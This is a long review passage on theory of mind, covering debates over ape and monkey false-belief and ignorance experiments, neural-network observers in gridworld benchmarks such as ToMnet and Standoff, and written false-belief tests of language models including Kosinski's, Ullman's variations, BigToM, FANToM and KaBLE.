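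Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) used the apes' own experience to control for visible cues. Each ape first encountered one of two barriers that looked alike from a distance, but up close one was opaque and the other see-through. The apes then watched an object move while an actor was behind a similar barrier. Only the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked ahead to where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be.

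As with the blindfolds, the actor behaved identically for both groups, so the result is strong evidence that apes attribute perception. It is weaker evidence that they attribute belief, because an ape that has worked out that the actor missed the move could still rely on the rule that agents return to where they last saw an object. The ape would then be attributing seeing to the actor, not just tracking the direction of the actor's head, so it would be using a mental state as well as a rule. It might be tracking something like Butterfill and Apperly's registration.

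### Ignorance or no expectation

A monkey that looks equally long whichever box a mistaken person reaches into may expect the person to choose at random, or it may have no expectation about the choice. In *Ignorance matters*, Royka and Jara-Ettinger (2021) argue that researchers have too often ignored this difference. Many experiments compare a knowledgeable agent with an ignorant one in a single task. An animal can pass by representing knowledge alone, ignorance alone, or both, so passing does not show that it represents both.

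In competitive feeding, a subordinate could leave food to informed rivals and take it from uninformed ones without ever representing ignorance. She would only need to take any food she can see unless she represents a dominant as knowing where it is. Representing ignorance may also be more demanding than representing knowledge. The simplest way to do it is to represent that someone does *not* know something, which requires a kind of negation, and Royka and Jara-Ettinger cite evidence that monkeys and apes have little capacity for negation. Even an animal that could represent ignorance would need to work out how an ignorant agent acts, for example that it will look for information.

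The two possibilities predict different reactions when an agent does something very unlikely. An ignorant agent should rarely find an object among 50 boxes at the first attempt, so an observer that represents the agent's ignorance should be surprised if it does, while an observer with no expectation should not. *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks* (Royka, Horschler and colleagues, 2024) used unlikely actions to test what rhesus monkeys expect when they fail false belief tasks. In three studies, the monkeys showed no expectation about what an agent with a false belief would do, even when it did something highly unlikely, though they passed a closely matched control.

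Royka and colleagues conclude that once the scene changes outside the agent's view, monkeys no longer represent what the agent was aware of before. On this interpretation, a monkey stops predicting what the agent will do, rather than coming to see him as ignorant of where the object is. The simulated observers with limited capacity make similar errors, but their "ignorant" record could stand for either attributing ignorance or making no prediction, because the simulated agents only ever choose a box.

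Monkeys may not always fail in this way, though. Hayashi and colleagues reported in 2020 that macaques' gaze anticipates actions based on false beliefs.

### The dispute over pointing bonobos

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, set out to show that apes represent ignorance. Each of three male bonobos sat across a table from a human partner and watched a second experimenter hide food under one of three upturned cups on the table. The partner sat behind a screen, which had a window in the knowledge trials and was solid in the ignorance trials. Once the screen was gone, he waited ten seconds, looking over the cups and asking aloud where the food was. The bonobo received the food only if the partner found it.

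Each bonobo had 24 trials in which its partner had seen the food being hidden and 24 in which he had not. The odds that a bonobo would point were about three and a half times as high when the partner had not seen the hiding, and the bonobos also pointed sooner in those trials. When they pointed, they usually chose the right cup. In a control experiment, one of the three bonobos pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, which suggests that he was not just reaching for the food. The partner acted the same way after the hiding whether or not he knew where the food was, so the bonobos could not have used his behaviour at that stage as a cue.

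Townrow and Krupenye concluded that bonobos can represent a partner's ignorance alongside their own knowledge of where the food is. They linked this to reports that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls about a snake when nearby group members have not seen it.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, replied that the bonobos may have had no representation of the partner's mind in the ignorance trials. They compare the bonobo's situation to that of a prisoner chained in a dungeon with the key outside the window. If a stranger walks past, the prisoner will bang on the window and point to the key, even with no idea what the stranger knows. Similarly, a bonobo that cannot predict its partner has good reason to point, because this makes the partner more likely to pick the right cup. The bonobo does not need to point only when it represents the partner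 as knowing which cup is right.

They asked for tests of *positive predictions*, definite expectations about what an ignorant agent will do. The table shows why such predictions could settle the question when pointing can't.

| How the observer represents the partner | Useful to point? | Expects him to look for information? | Surprised if he finds the food first time among 50 cups? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
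| As knowing | no | no | no |
| As ignorant | yes | yes | yes |
| Not at all | yes | no expectation | no |

In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) suggest that the pointing could be partial evidence of a positive prediction. The bonobos may have pointed because they predicted that an ignorant partner was unlikely to find the food. Townrow and Krupenye also argue that this interpretation fits best with other evidence that apes can track states that differ from reality, such as the false-belief studies by Krupenye, Kano and Buttelmann. But they agree that their experiment alone can't rule out Royka and Santos's explanation, and endorse the proposed tests. The false-belief studies support their interpretation only if apes pass them by attributing beliefs, which is disputed.

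Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, separately objected that the task was not new to the bonobos. In many practice trials, a partner who had watched the hiding gave them the food whether or not they pointed. The knowledge trials were almost identical to these, so the bonobos may have carried on as before. In the ignorance trials, a partner who got no help would find the food only a third of the time, which could have taught the bonobos to point. They may also have learned long before the experiment that pointing at food helps them get it.

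Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test trials. This is evidence that the bonobos did not pick up the habit there, but they could have learned it earlier. In an earlier experiment by Tauzin and colleagues, designed so that prior practice could not help, apes changed how they pointed, but unlike human infants they did not give an ignorant partner more useful information. Townrow and Krupenye attribute the different outcomes partly to their own practice trials, which taught the bonobos that an informed partner would help them, but Tauzin objects to those trials. A looking-time test with many cups could avoid this disagreement, because the ape would only have to watch and would not be rewarded for a correct expectation.

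## Neural networks trained to predict or outwit other agents

The dispute over the pointing bonobos was partly about what they had learned before the test. Researchers choose every example a neural network learns from, so they can leave out mistaken agents and then test the network on them. Since 2018, several teams have used networks as observers in this way, mostly in *gridworlds*, small maps of squares on which agents move one square at a time.

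### ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a three-part observer called ToMnet and trained it to predict how agents would behave in mazes.

1. The *character net* condenses an agent's past episodes into a set of numbers that describes that agent.
2. The *mental state net* does the same for the current episode so far.
3. The *prediction net* combines both with a map of the maze and predicts the agent's next move, which objects it will collect and where it will spend its time.

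Each part is named for what its designers hoped it would do. Training rewarded only accurate predictions of behaviour, so the mental state net did not have to represent anything like a belief.

The agents were neural networks too. Each had to reach a star and then collect its favourite of four coloured objects. It had a memory but saw only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it, while ToMnet saw the whole maze. To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the four objects a 10% chance of swapping places whenever an agent stepped on the star. The agent saw a swap only if it happened within two squares. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 such agents and tested it on 40 new ones.

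For its version of the Sally scene, "Machine Theory of Mind" steered an agent past its favourite object to a star, placed either near the object or far from it. When the agent could see the objects swap places, it became much less likely to turn back. When it could not see the swap, it was as likely to turn back as it was without one. ToMnet predicted both results. In ordinary mazes, it also predicted that mistaken agents would correct their course later. Its predictions were much the same even when its training had included no swaps.

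Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that an implicit understanding of false belief can arise just from observing competent agents. But ToMnet could have produced both results without representing belief, if it had learned only that changes near an agent affect its next move and distant changes do not. This would also fit a flaw in ToMnet's predictions, in which the effect of a change faded gradually with distance although the agents' sight stopped abruptly at two squares. ToMnet could have learned this pattern from training without swaps, because an agent's next step usually depends more on what is close to it. The tests also used only agents that had already seen their favourite object, so they included no ignorant agent for comparison.

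In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. ToMnet learned to do so, and correctly predicted that agents with a narrower view would make more false reports. However, the reports did not affect the agents' behaviour, and ToMnet needed thousands of them for training. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that real-world observers rarely have such direct access to others' beliefs.

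*Mind the gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) reviewed deep-learning work on theory of mind and concluded that shortcuts could explain many of the findings because the tasks were too narrow. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about ToMnet-N, a later version of ToMnet. ToMnet-N passed a false-belief test, but about 10% of its training data consisted of false-belief scenes, so it could have learned the pattern from them.

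### A separate channel for beliefs

One remedy is to design the network to estimate an agent's beliefs separately. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, did this for simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations, such as places to eat. All the destinations are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five of them are closed. The network receives some of the pedestrian's earlier walks and the start of the current one. It estimates what the pedestrian likes and which destinations the pedestrian believes are open. It then predicts where the pedestrian is going, using only those two estimates and the current path. For example, a pedestrian who has stopped going somewhere they used to visit often may think it has closed.

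The belief estimates were poor. The network was right about 76% of the individual beliefs, but marking every place as open would have been right about 82–89% of the time. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of false beliefs that the network found with the share of its reported false beliefs that were real. The network scored 33%, while marking every place as closed would have scored between 20% and 31%, assuming the different patterns of belief were equally common.

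When Doering and colleagues edited the belief channel to mark the pedestrian's destination as closed, the network also gave that destination a lower probability, so the channel does affect its output. Yet a version with no belief channel predicted destinations almost as well, to within one percentage point, while removing the channel for preferences made predictions considerably worse. A network trained only to predict destinations would therefore have gained little from tracking beliefs. Quillien and Taylor-Davies's observers with limited capacity left out beliefs for a similar reason.

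Training can raise an agent's score on a false-belief test, but the higher score doesn't show where the ability came from. *ToM2Vec* (2026) describes language-model agents that learn to form compact descriptions of their partners. In a Sally-style test, an overseer watched two players and then said where one of them would look for each ingredient. The trained overseer scored 0.88 over 50 runs, up from 0.74 before training. Taking the most common of several sampled answers, a much simpler method, also scored 0.88.

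### Competing for food by trial and error

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) adapts the competitive feeding task from chimpanzees to a gridworld, where the observer is rewarded for its own actions, whereas ToMnet only watches. The subordinate was a network trained by *reinforcement learning*, which means trial and error guided by rewards. It gained 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant could not see, lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant could see, and lost 0.1 for every step. After 20 million steps, the best version took the food in 93% of the trials in which the dominant could not see it and left it alone in 99% of the others.

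How well a network did depended heavily on how it received the scene. The successful version had a first-person view and moved relative to the direction it was facing. Versions with a fixed map did worse. But when Labash and colleagues trained separate networks only to judge whether the dominant could see the food, those given the map learned much faster. They also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of the four kinds of subordinate. For three of the kinds, the classifier could reliably detect whether the dominant saw the food, although only one kind did well at the task. Some networks therefore had the information but did not use it to make good choices, so failure at the task is weak evidence that a network lacks information about what a rival can see.

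Success in this task does not require attributing knowledge or belief either. The right choice depends only on whether the dominant can see the food now, which follows from where the food and the dominant are and which way the dominant is facing. The subordinate never has to remember what the dominant saw earlier. Labash and colleagues accept that their network used simple cues, and call its achievement "level 0" perspective taking because it needed extensive training on the same task, which the chimpanzees did not.

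### The Standoff benchmark

A test of belief must include events that the rival misses. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024), in *Standoff*, built a gridworld with such events, based on the protocol that Penn and Povinelli proposed for chimpanzees. A player and an opponent face each other across five boxes. While they wait, a large treat and a small treat go into different boxes, and each may then move to another box. The player sees every event, but a wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. Both are then free to move, and curtains hide their movements from each other. The opponent starts closer to the boxes, so it wins if both choose the same one. The player should pick the best treat that the opponent will not reach.

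The opponent follows fixed rules:

- It goes to where it last saw the large treat.
- If it never saw the large treat, it goes to where it last saw the small one.
- If it saw neither, it goes to the closest box.

It can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which gives nine *regimes*. The table, derived from the rules, shows which treat the player should take in each.

| Opponent's belief about the large treat | True belief about the small treat | False belief about the small treat | No belief about the small treat |
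| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | small | small | small |
| False | large | large | large |
| None | large | large, unless the opponent is heading for its box by mistake | large, unless it is in the closest box |

Michelson and colleagues generated the trials systematically. The opponent sees zero, one or two of the placements, there are up to two moves, and the opponent sees none, some or all of them. This gives 18 combinations. Three special kinds of event, such as the two treats trading places, raise the number to 66. Specifying which treat comes first and which events the opponent misses gives 296 event orders. Different timings and choices of boxes, with and without an opponent, bring the total to 47,040 trials, far more than an experimenter could run with a chimpanzee.

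### A doubly mistaken opponent

In the hardest regime, the opponent has no belief about the large treat and a false belief about the small one.

1. The wall blocks the opponent's view while the large treat goes into box 2.
2. The wall opens, and the opponent sees the small treat go into box 4.
3. The wall blocks its view again, and the two treats trade places.

The opponent now falsely believes that the small treat is the only one and that it is in box 4. The opponent therefore goes to box 4 and finds the large treat by accident. The player should go to box 2 and settle for the small treat.

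In a second version, the last step moves the small treat to box 5 and leaves the large treat in box 2. The opponent still goes to box 4, which is now empty, so the player should take the large treat. In both versions, the opponent has never seen the large treat and is wrong about where the small one is. A player that applied the two rules of perceptual access reasoning would conclude that the opponent does not know about the large treat and so will not get it. This player would go for the large treat both times and get nothing in the first version. To choose correctly, a player has to work out which box the opponent will go to. The opponent ends up at the large treat by accident in 34.5% of the trials in this regime, so always choosing the large treat would be right only 65.5% of the time.

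### Which treat, or which belief?

Michelson and colleagues used a small network with a memory and no special parts for reasoning about others. They trained it by showing it a sequence of five frames and the correct box for each trial, rather than by reward. When trained on all nine regimes, it scored at least 97% on them. They point out that a network could reach this score by memorising a separate rule for each kind of situation.

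They therefore trained other networks on all the trials without an opponent, plus the trials from just one regime with an opponent. Networks trained with fully informed opponents, which mimics the training stages of Penn and Povinelli's protocol, did badly when the opponent was uninformed or misinformed. In general, a network did almost perfectly on a new regime if the best treat to take was usually the same size as in its training, and poorly otherwise. It seems to have learned something like "take the small treat if there is an opponent". None of the networks generalised well to the regime with the doubly mistaken opponent, where the right size varies from trial to trial.

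This is good evidence that the networks did not track beliefs, but weaker evidence that they could not have learned to. If every opponent in training knows where both treats are, a network can be right every time by always taking the small treat. Working out where the opponent will go is more complicated and gives the same answers, so the training does not favour it.

A network can also fail for reasons unrelated to the opponent. Michelson and colleagues trained some networks on the events of a single regime with no opponent, so that the right answer was always the large treat. Most of these networks did poorly on other regimes even without an opponent, apparently because they had not learned to follow a treat through unfamiliar sequences of events. This problem is less likely to affect the networks in the main comparison, because their training included every sequence without an opponent.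 If they failed when an opponent was present, losing track of the treats is probably not the only reason.

### Taking the observer apart

A single network gives only a final answer, so it is hard to tell which step went wrong. *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) divides the task into modules. One chain of modules infers what the player sees and where it should expect the treats to be. A matching chain infers what the opponent sees, what it therefore believes and which box it will choose. A last module compares the outputs of the two chains and picks a box for the player.

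The system keeps a separate record of where the opponent believes each treat to be, much like the robot that ran on epistemic logic. With hand-written rules in every module, it scored 100% on all the trials. The modules therefore contain everything the task needs, so any drop in the score after replacing a module comes from the replacement.

Michelson and colleagues first replaced one module at a time with a random one.

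- Without a working final choice, the score fell to 20%, which is chance with five boxes.
- Without a working record of the player's own beliefs, it fell to chance or close to it.
- Without a working estimate of the opponent's view, beliefs or choice, the system was still perfect when there was no opponent, but did worse when there was one. Randomising the opponent's view did the most damage in the trials that included false beliefs.

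Next, they replaced modules with small networks that had to learn from limited experience. They sorted the trials into four groups: no opponent; a fully informed opponent; an opponent that had missed the large treat or both treats and had seen no moves; and all other trials, including every false-belief trial. The first training set contained only the first group, and each later set added the next group. They trained twenty networks for each setting and tested the three that fitted their training data best, so the results describe good runs rather than typical ones.

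Modules that detected treats for the player worked well everywhere, even after training without an opponent. Modules that detected when the wall blocked the opponent's view did worst. After training on the simpler sets, systems with a learned module of this kind chose correctly in only 40–52% of the most complex trials. The module's task is trivial, since it only has to detect whether a wall is there at each of five moments. However, the system learned only from whether its final choice of box was right. If every opponent in training is informed, a module that always outputs a clear view causes no errors, so training does not correct it.

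A learned module for the opponent's beliefs also worked when the opponent was mistaken, after training on opponents that had missed a treat but held no false beliefs. The hand-written modules around it supplied what the opponent had seen, so it only had to learn to store the last place where the opponent saw each treat. The module for the player's own beliefs reached only 88% on new trials, although its training had included the same kinds of moves. So some of the difficulty comes from learning any belief module inside such a system, regardless of whose beliefs it tracks.

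### Learning about others from oneself

*Simulation theory* holds that people understand someone else by imagining themselves in the other person's place. If so, an observer that can follow treats for itself should be able to do the same for an opponent by reusing that ability. Michelson and colleagues tested this by sharing parameters, the numbers a network learns, between each pair of matching modules. In one version the shared modules learned from both the player's and the opponent's side of the task, and in another only from the player's.

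Neither version consistently did better on new trials than separate modules did. One possible reason is that the player always sees everything, so it can't learn from its own experience how missing an event affects a belief. Michelson and colleagues tried to address this by hiding random moments from the player, gradually increasing the share hidden to half. This improved the modules that detect treats when they shared parameters, but it did not reliably help the others, and it often made the training data harder to learn. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) describes a more direct approach, in which the player trades roles with the opponent.

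These results count against one simple version of simulation theory for machines. They are weak evidence about people, because people often miss events and learn not only from choosing boxes but also from talking to others.

### Models of what primates do

Computer models can also be fitted to animals' behaviour. *Differences Between Human and Non-Human Primate Theory of Mind* (Horschler and colleagues, 2023) turned rival theories of primate social cognition into seven models and compared them with results from classic experiments on seeing and knowing. The models differed in how complex a primate's representations of others could be. Each could also vary in how much the animal relied on its conclusions about others when it acted, since an animal may work out what a rival knows and still choose badly, for instance through lack of motivation.

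The main finding of the conference version is its title, *Multiple representational theories explain non-human primate perspective-taking*. If several theories explain the same data, a good fit alone doesn't show which one is right. With trained networks, researchers can instead choose what the observer represents, as in the modular system, and see which tasks it fails.

### What control over training can settle

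Sceptics about ape theory of mind can always suggest that an animal learned a rule earlier in its life. Researchers can check this for a network by looking at its training. If no mistaken opponent appeared there, the network can't have learned a rule from watching one. Researchers can also train many copies on different experience, switch off one part at a time, and stop all learning before the test begins. Stopping learning would have removed the worry that the bonobos learned to point during the trials.

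*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models trained on stories with exploitable shortcuts also learned mainly the shortcuts, with every training method tested.

But this control makes success easier to interpret than failure. A chimpanzee has years of experience with rivals that see some things and miss others. A Standoff network trained only against informed opponents has none, so it is a poor model of a chimpanzee that fails the same test. The fairest comparison would use a network trained broadly against rivals in other settings, so that only the test situations were new.

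### What a fixed opponent leaves out

Even a network that passed every Standoff trial without having trained on mistaken opponents might not be attributing beliefs. The designers programmed the opponent to always go to where it last saw the best treat it knows of, so a player could predict all of its choices, including the accidental ones, by learning that rule. The benchmark can expose a player that tracks only perceptual access, or one that always takes the small treat, but it can't distinguish a player that has learned the opponent's rule from one that attributes beliefs.

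The rules also make ignorance too easy to handle. Michelson and colleagues wanted the opponent's behaviour to be always predictable, so an opponent that has seen neither treat goes to a fixed box. An ignorant chimpanzee would guess or look around. A network can therefore treat "no belief" as another fixed destination, and Standoff can't test whether it predicts that an ignorant agent will search for information. Royka and Santos wanted to know whether bonobos expect this. The opponent also never allows for the possibility that something moved while the wall was up. ToMnet's agents were more realistic in this respect, because they had learned to allow for unseen swaps and corrected their course.

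Accidentally true belief also gets little attention. If the two treats swap places twice behind the wall, the opponent's beliefs about them are true only by luck. Michelson and colleagues do not yet separate such cases from knowledge, although apes, monkeys and many children respond differently to the two.

The software would allow harder tests. In *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, an earlier description of Standoff, Michelson and colleagues note that users can give the opponent any behaviour, and that irrational opponents also deserve study. They also describe a version in which the player does best by following the opponent to its box instead of avoiding it. A player that predicts the opponent's move separately could keep that prediction and change only its own choice. But a test that separates belief from the rule about last-seen places would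 need an opponent that sometimes forms a belief without seeing the treat, for example by finding one of two possible boxes empty and concluding that the treat is in the other.

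## Written tests of language models

Researchers who train a small network can keep mistaken opponents out of its training. They can't do this with a *language model*, a neural network that learns to predict text, because its developers train it on a vast amount of human writing. That writing includes many stories about people who are wrong, and probably the published literature on Sally and Maxi. But a language model can read a story and answer questions about it, so researchers can give it hundreds of versions of a test designed for children, each in a new conversation with no memory of the others. In these tests the model is the observer and a character in the story is the agent.

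### One story in matched versions

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 models on 40 false-belief tasks. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. John comes home wanting to play with the cat, and the model completes the sentence "John will look for the cat in the". A model can get this right without considering what John believes, so each task also had three versions in which the character's belief is true. The table shows all four versions of John's task, with the answers a model would give if it used each of three shortcuts.

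| What happens | Right answer | Shortcut: where the cat is | Shortcut: John is always wrong | Shortcut: where John last saw the cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark moves the cat while John is away | basket | box | basket | basket |
| John watches Mark move it | box | box | basket | box |
| Mark moves it while John is away, then phones to tell him | box | box | basket | basket |
| Mark takes it out while John is away, then puts it back | basket | basket | box | basket |

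Each shortcut gives the wrong answer in at least one version. The phone call is especially useful because it separates what John believes from where he last saw the cat. Most of the experiments with apes and trained networks could not separate the two. In the last version, John's belief is accidentally true, though Kosinski counts it simply as true. Chimpanzees, rhesus monkeys and young children often fail tests involving accidentally true beliefs. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 chose the basket 100% of the time, but the cat really is in the basket, so the model could have answered correctly from the cat's location alone.

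Kosinski also swapped the basket and the box in every story, so that a model biased towards one word would fail. Each version tested the model on both where the cat was and where John would look for it. This separates a failure to follow the story from a failure to attribute a belief. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses true-belief stories as a baseline for the same reason.

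A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly, which would happen about once in 65,000 tasks if it answered by coin toss. GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90% of an earlier set of tasks. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when it also had to answer the true-belief versions correctly. ChatGPT-4's score fell less, from 95% to 75%, which Kosinski compares with the score of six-year-olds.

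That comparison is rough because children aren't scored this strictly. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of the questions right would solve about 19% of the tasks, and one that got 98% right would solve about 72%. Errors tend to cluster, but a model that scores 20% can still have got most of the individual questions right.

Kosinski's tasks don't test ignorance, because John has a definite belief in every version. They therefore can't show whether a model would also attribute a belief to a character who has none. The closest case came when Kosinski revealed the story one sentence at a time. Before the story had placed the cat anywhere, ChatGPT-4 predicted 61% of the time that John would go to the box and 31% of the time that he would go to the basket. But the model had no information then about where the cat was either.

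### Small changes to the story

In another of Kosinski's tasks, Sam finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and she can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes it contains chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to the task that should have altered the answer.

| Change | What Sam should believe is in the bag | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
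| --- | --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |

Ullman also changed the cat story so that both men come home, and asked where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark had moved the cat to the box himself, but GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he thinks it is in the basket. The model seems to have completed a familiar kind of story in which people look in the wrong place.

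In the version where Sam can't read, she doesn't know what is in the bag, but the sentence the model has to complete, "She believes that the bag is full of", doesn't allow that answer. A fairer test would let the model answer that she doesn't know.

For the transparent bag, a different prompt, "She loves eating", made "popcorn" the more likely answer. Ullman had first reported the opposite because an accidental double space in the story made "chocolate" more likely.

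Ullman and Kosinski disagree about how to weigh such failures. Ullman compares the model to a machine that answers 100 easy multiplication questions and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Ullman argues that averaging its scores would hide that it has not learned to multiply. Kosinski objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures can't show how often a model succeeds. Ullman's examples show that GPT-3.5 did not reliably use what the characters had seen and heard, but they don't establish how often it failed.

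Some of the failures may have had little to do with belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories step by step and found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, report that GPT-4 made fewer of these errors when told explicitly that the character could see through the object. Missing this inference does not explain the error about Mark, who knew where the cat was because he had put it there himself.

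People also find the altered stories surprisingly hard. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave variations of this kind to 757 people and to GPT models in late 2023. The GPT models did poorly, but people also failed on half of the variations.

By 2023, ordinary false-belief stories were no longer a useful test of language models. In Strachan and colleagues' main experiment that year, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B all scored at or near the maximum on both new and published stories. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) takes it as established that language models pass such tests, and studies how they do it.

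Training on published tests makes such scores harder to interpret. Kosinski's research assistant wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models in the study were trained on data from before September 2021, so the models are unlikely to have seen the stories. The stories and their variations have now been public for years. A model from 2026 may solve them by inferring what John believes or because it was trained on the answers. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), in a survey published in *ToM4AI 2025*, describe this kind of contamination as a problem for many theory-of-mind benchmarks.

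### Inferring beliefs from actions, and actions from beliefs

Gandhi and colleagues used templates to produce new stories in bulk for a benchmark called BigToM. Each template has slots for what a character wants, does, sees and believes, and for an event that changes the situation. GPT-4 filled in 200 templates, and the researchers combined the sentences into 25 conditions, making 5,000 test items. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Adding or removing a sentence in which Noor sees the swap changes only her belief.

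The benchmark tests three kinds of inference:

- *Forward belief:* the model reads whether Noor saw the swap and says what she believes.
- *Forward action:* the model reads the same facts and says what she will do.
- *Backward belief:* the model reads only what the character does, and has to infer both what the character saw and what the character believes.

The backward version is closest to the problem of inferring Sally's belief from her walk to the basket. In one story, a pearl diver called Mei has spotted an oyster that she believes contains a pearl. An octopus opens it and reveals that it is empty. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster, which is the only evidence of whether she saw that it was empty. The right answer is that she still believes it contains a pearl. But she might also dive if she merely thought it could contain one, and the model can choose only between "contains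 a pearl" and "is empty". The item therefore tests whether a model can reject the belief that fits her action badly, but not whether it can tell false belief from uncertainty.

In 2023, Gandhi and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-65B, on stories that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's answers followed the same pattern as people's but were less reliable, and the other models performed poorly. Writing the stories may have given GPT-4 an advantage, since it would tend to write outcomes that it would also predict.

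FANToM, another benchmark from 2023, replaces the stories with conversations in which some people miss part of what the others say. To answer its questions about who has which information, a model must attribute ignorance as well as belief. A model that lists everyone or nobody as having the information will be wrong. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark that sorts such tests by the abilities they cover, lists FANToM as covering false beliefs about contents, false beliefs about locations, and beliefs about other people's beliefs. Neither FANToM nor two similar benchmarks, ToMi and Hi-ToM, covers mistakes about what a thing is, such as mistaking an object for something it looks like. Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind predicts that a simple method of tracking beliefs will fail in exactly those cases, so these benchmarks lack one way to distinguish such a method from a full grasp of belief.

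A model may correctly say what a character knows but fail to use that information. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests this by asking three questions about short stories. In one example, the milk in a closed carton has gone sour, and Sally takes the carton to the till. Does she know that the milk is sour? Will she pay for it or complain? If she pays, was that reasonable? The researchers tested 21 models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-5. Models did better on the first question than on the other two, and could recognise that a character was unaware of something yet still expect the character to act on it.

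Many four-year-olds do something similar when they say that Maxi doesn't know where his chocolate is and then predict that he will look in the right place. A model that makes this mistake predicts Sally's behaviour from the facts, even though it can correctly say that she doesn't know them. The first question also gives a hint by mentioning her knowledge, while the second does not. Predictions about behaviour are therefore a better guide to whether a model takes beliefs into account without being prompted. Strachan and colleagues cite related evidence that GPT models reasoned accurately about beliefs but had trouble using that reasoning to make their own decisions.

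### An ignorant speaker or an uncertain observer

A *faux pas* story requires the observer to recognise ignorance. Jill has just bought new curtains and put them up. Her friend Lisa comes round and says, "Oh, those curtains are horrible, I hope you're going to get some new ones." The question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

When Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 in April 2023, it did worse than people on this test, although it matched or beat them on all the others in the study. It identified that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew. GPT-4 may have been unable to infer that Lisa didn't know, or it may have inferred this but not committed to it in its answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't.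 With this wording, GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the original questions, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 sessions. However, the right answer was always that the speaker did not know, so a model that always gave that answer would also get full marks. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker did not know, suggested that the speaker knew, or suggested neither. LLaMA2-70B answered the last two versions in much the same way, so its high score probably reflected a bias towards attributing ignorance. GPT-4 distinguished all three. The table shows how often GPT-4 and people said that they could not tell, in tests from late 2023.

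| What the remark suggests | GPT-4 | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The speaker did not know | 6 of 90 (7%) | 11 of 303 (4%) |
| Neither | 42 of 90 (47%) | 28 of 303 (9%) |
| The speaker knew | 17 of 90 (19%) | 0 of 298 |

GPT-4's caution may have been reasonable. The story doesn't specify what Lisa knew, and when the remark gave no clue either way, "I can't tell" was arguably the best answer. Strachan and colleagues attribute the caution to training meant to stop models from making things up.

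The result also shows that adding a "don't know" option to a test is difficult, because the option can refer to the agent's ignorance or the observer's. "Lisa doesn't know whether the curtains are new" describes the agent's ignorance, while "I don't know whether Lisa knows" describes the observer's. An option such as "cannot be determined" covers only the observer's ignorance. A test that separates false belief from ignorance needs an option for each kind. Otherwise, a model that correctly infers that a character has no view will have no matching answer to select.

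### Belief, knowledge and fact

In all these stories the model has to work out what a character believes. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether a model can keep a belief that someone has just stated separate from the facts, which ought to be easier. Their benchmark, KaBLE, starts with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, such as history and medicine. Half are true, and half are true sentences with a detail changed to make them false. Putting each sentence into 13 tasks gives 13,000 questions. The simplest task about belief has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

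Suzgun and colleagues published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the averages below. The newer models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
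| Accuracy in judging true sentences | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false sentences | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when the belief is false, "I believe" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
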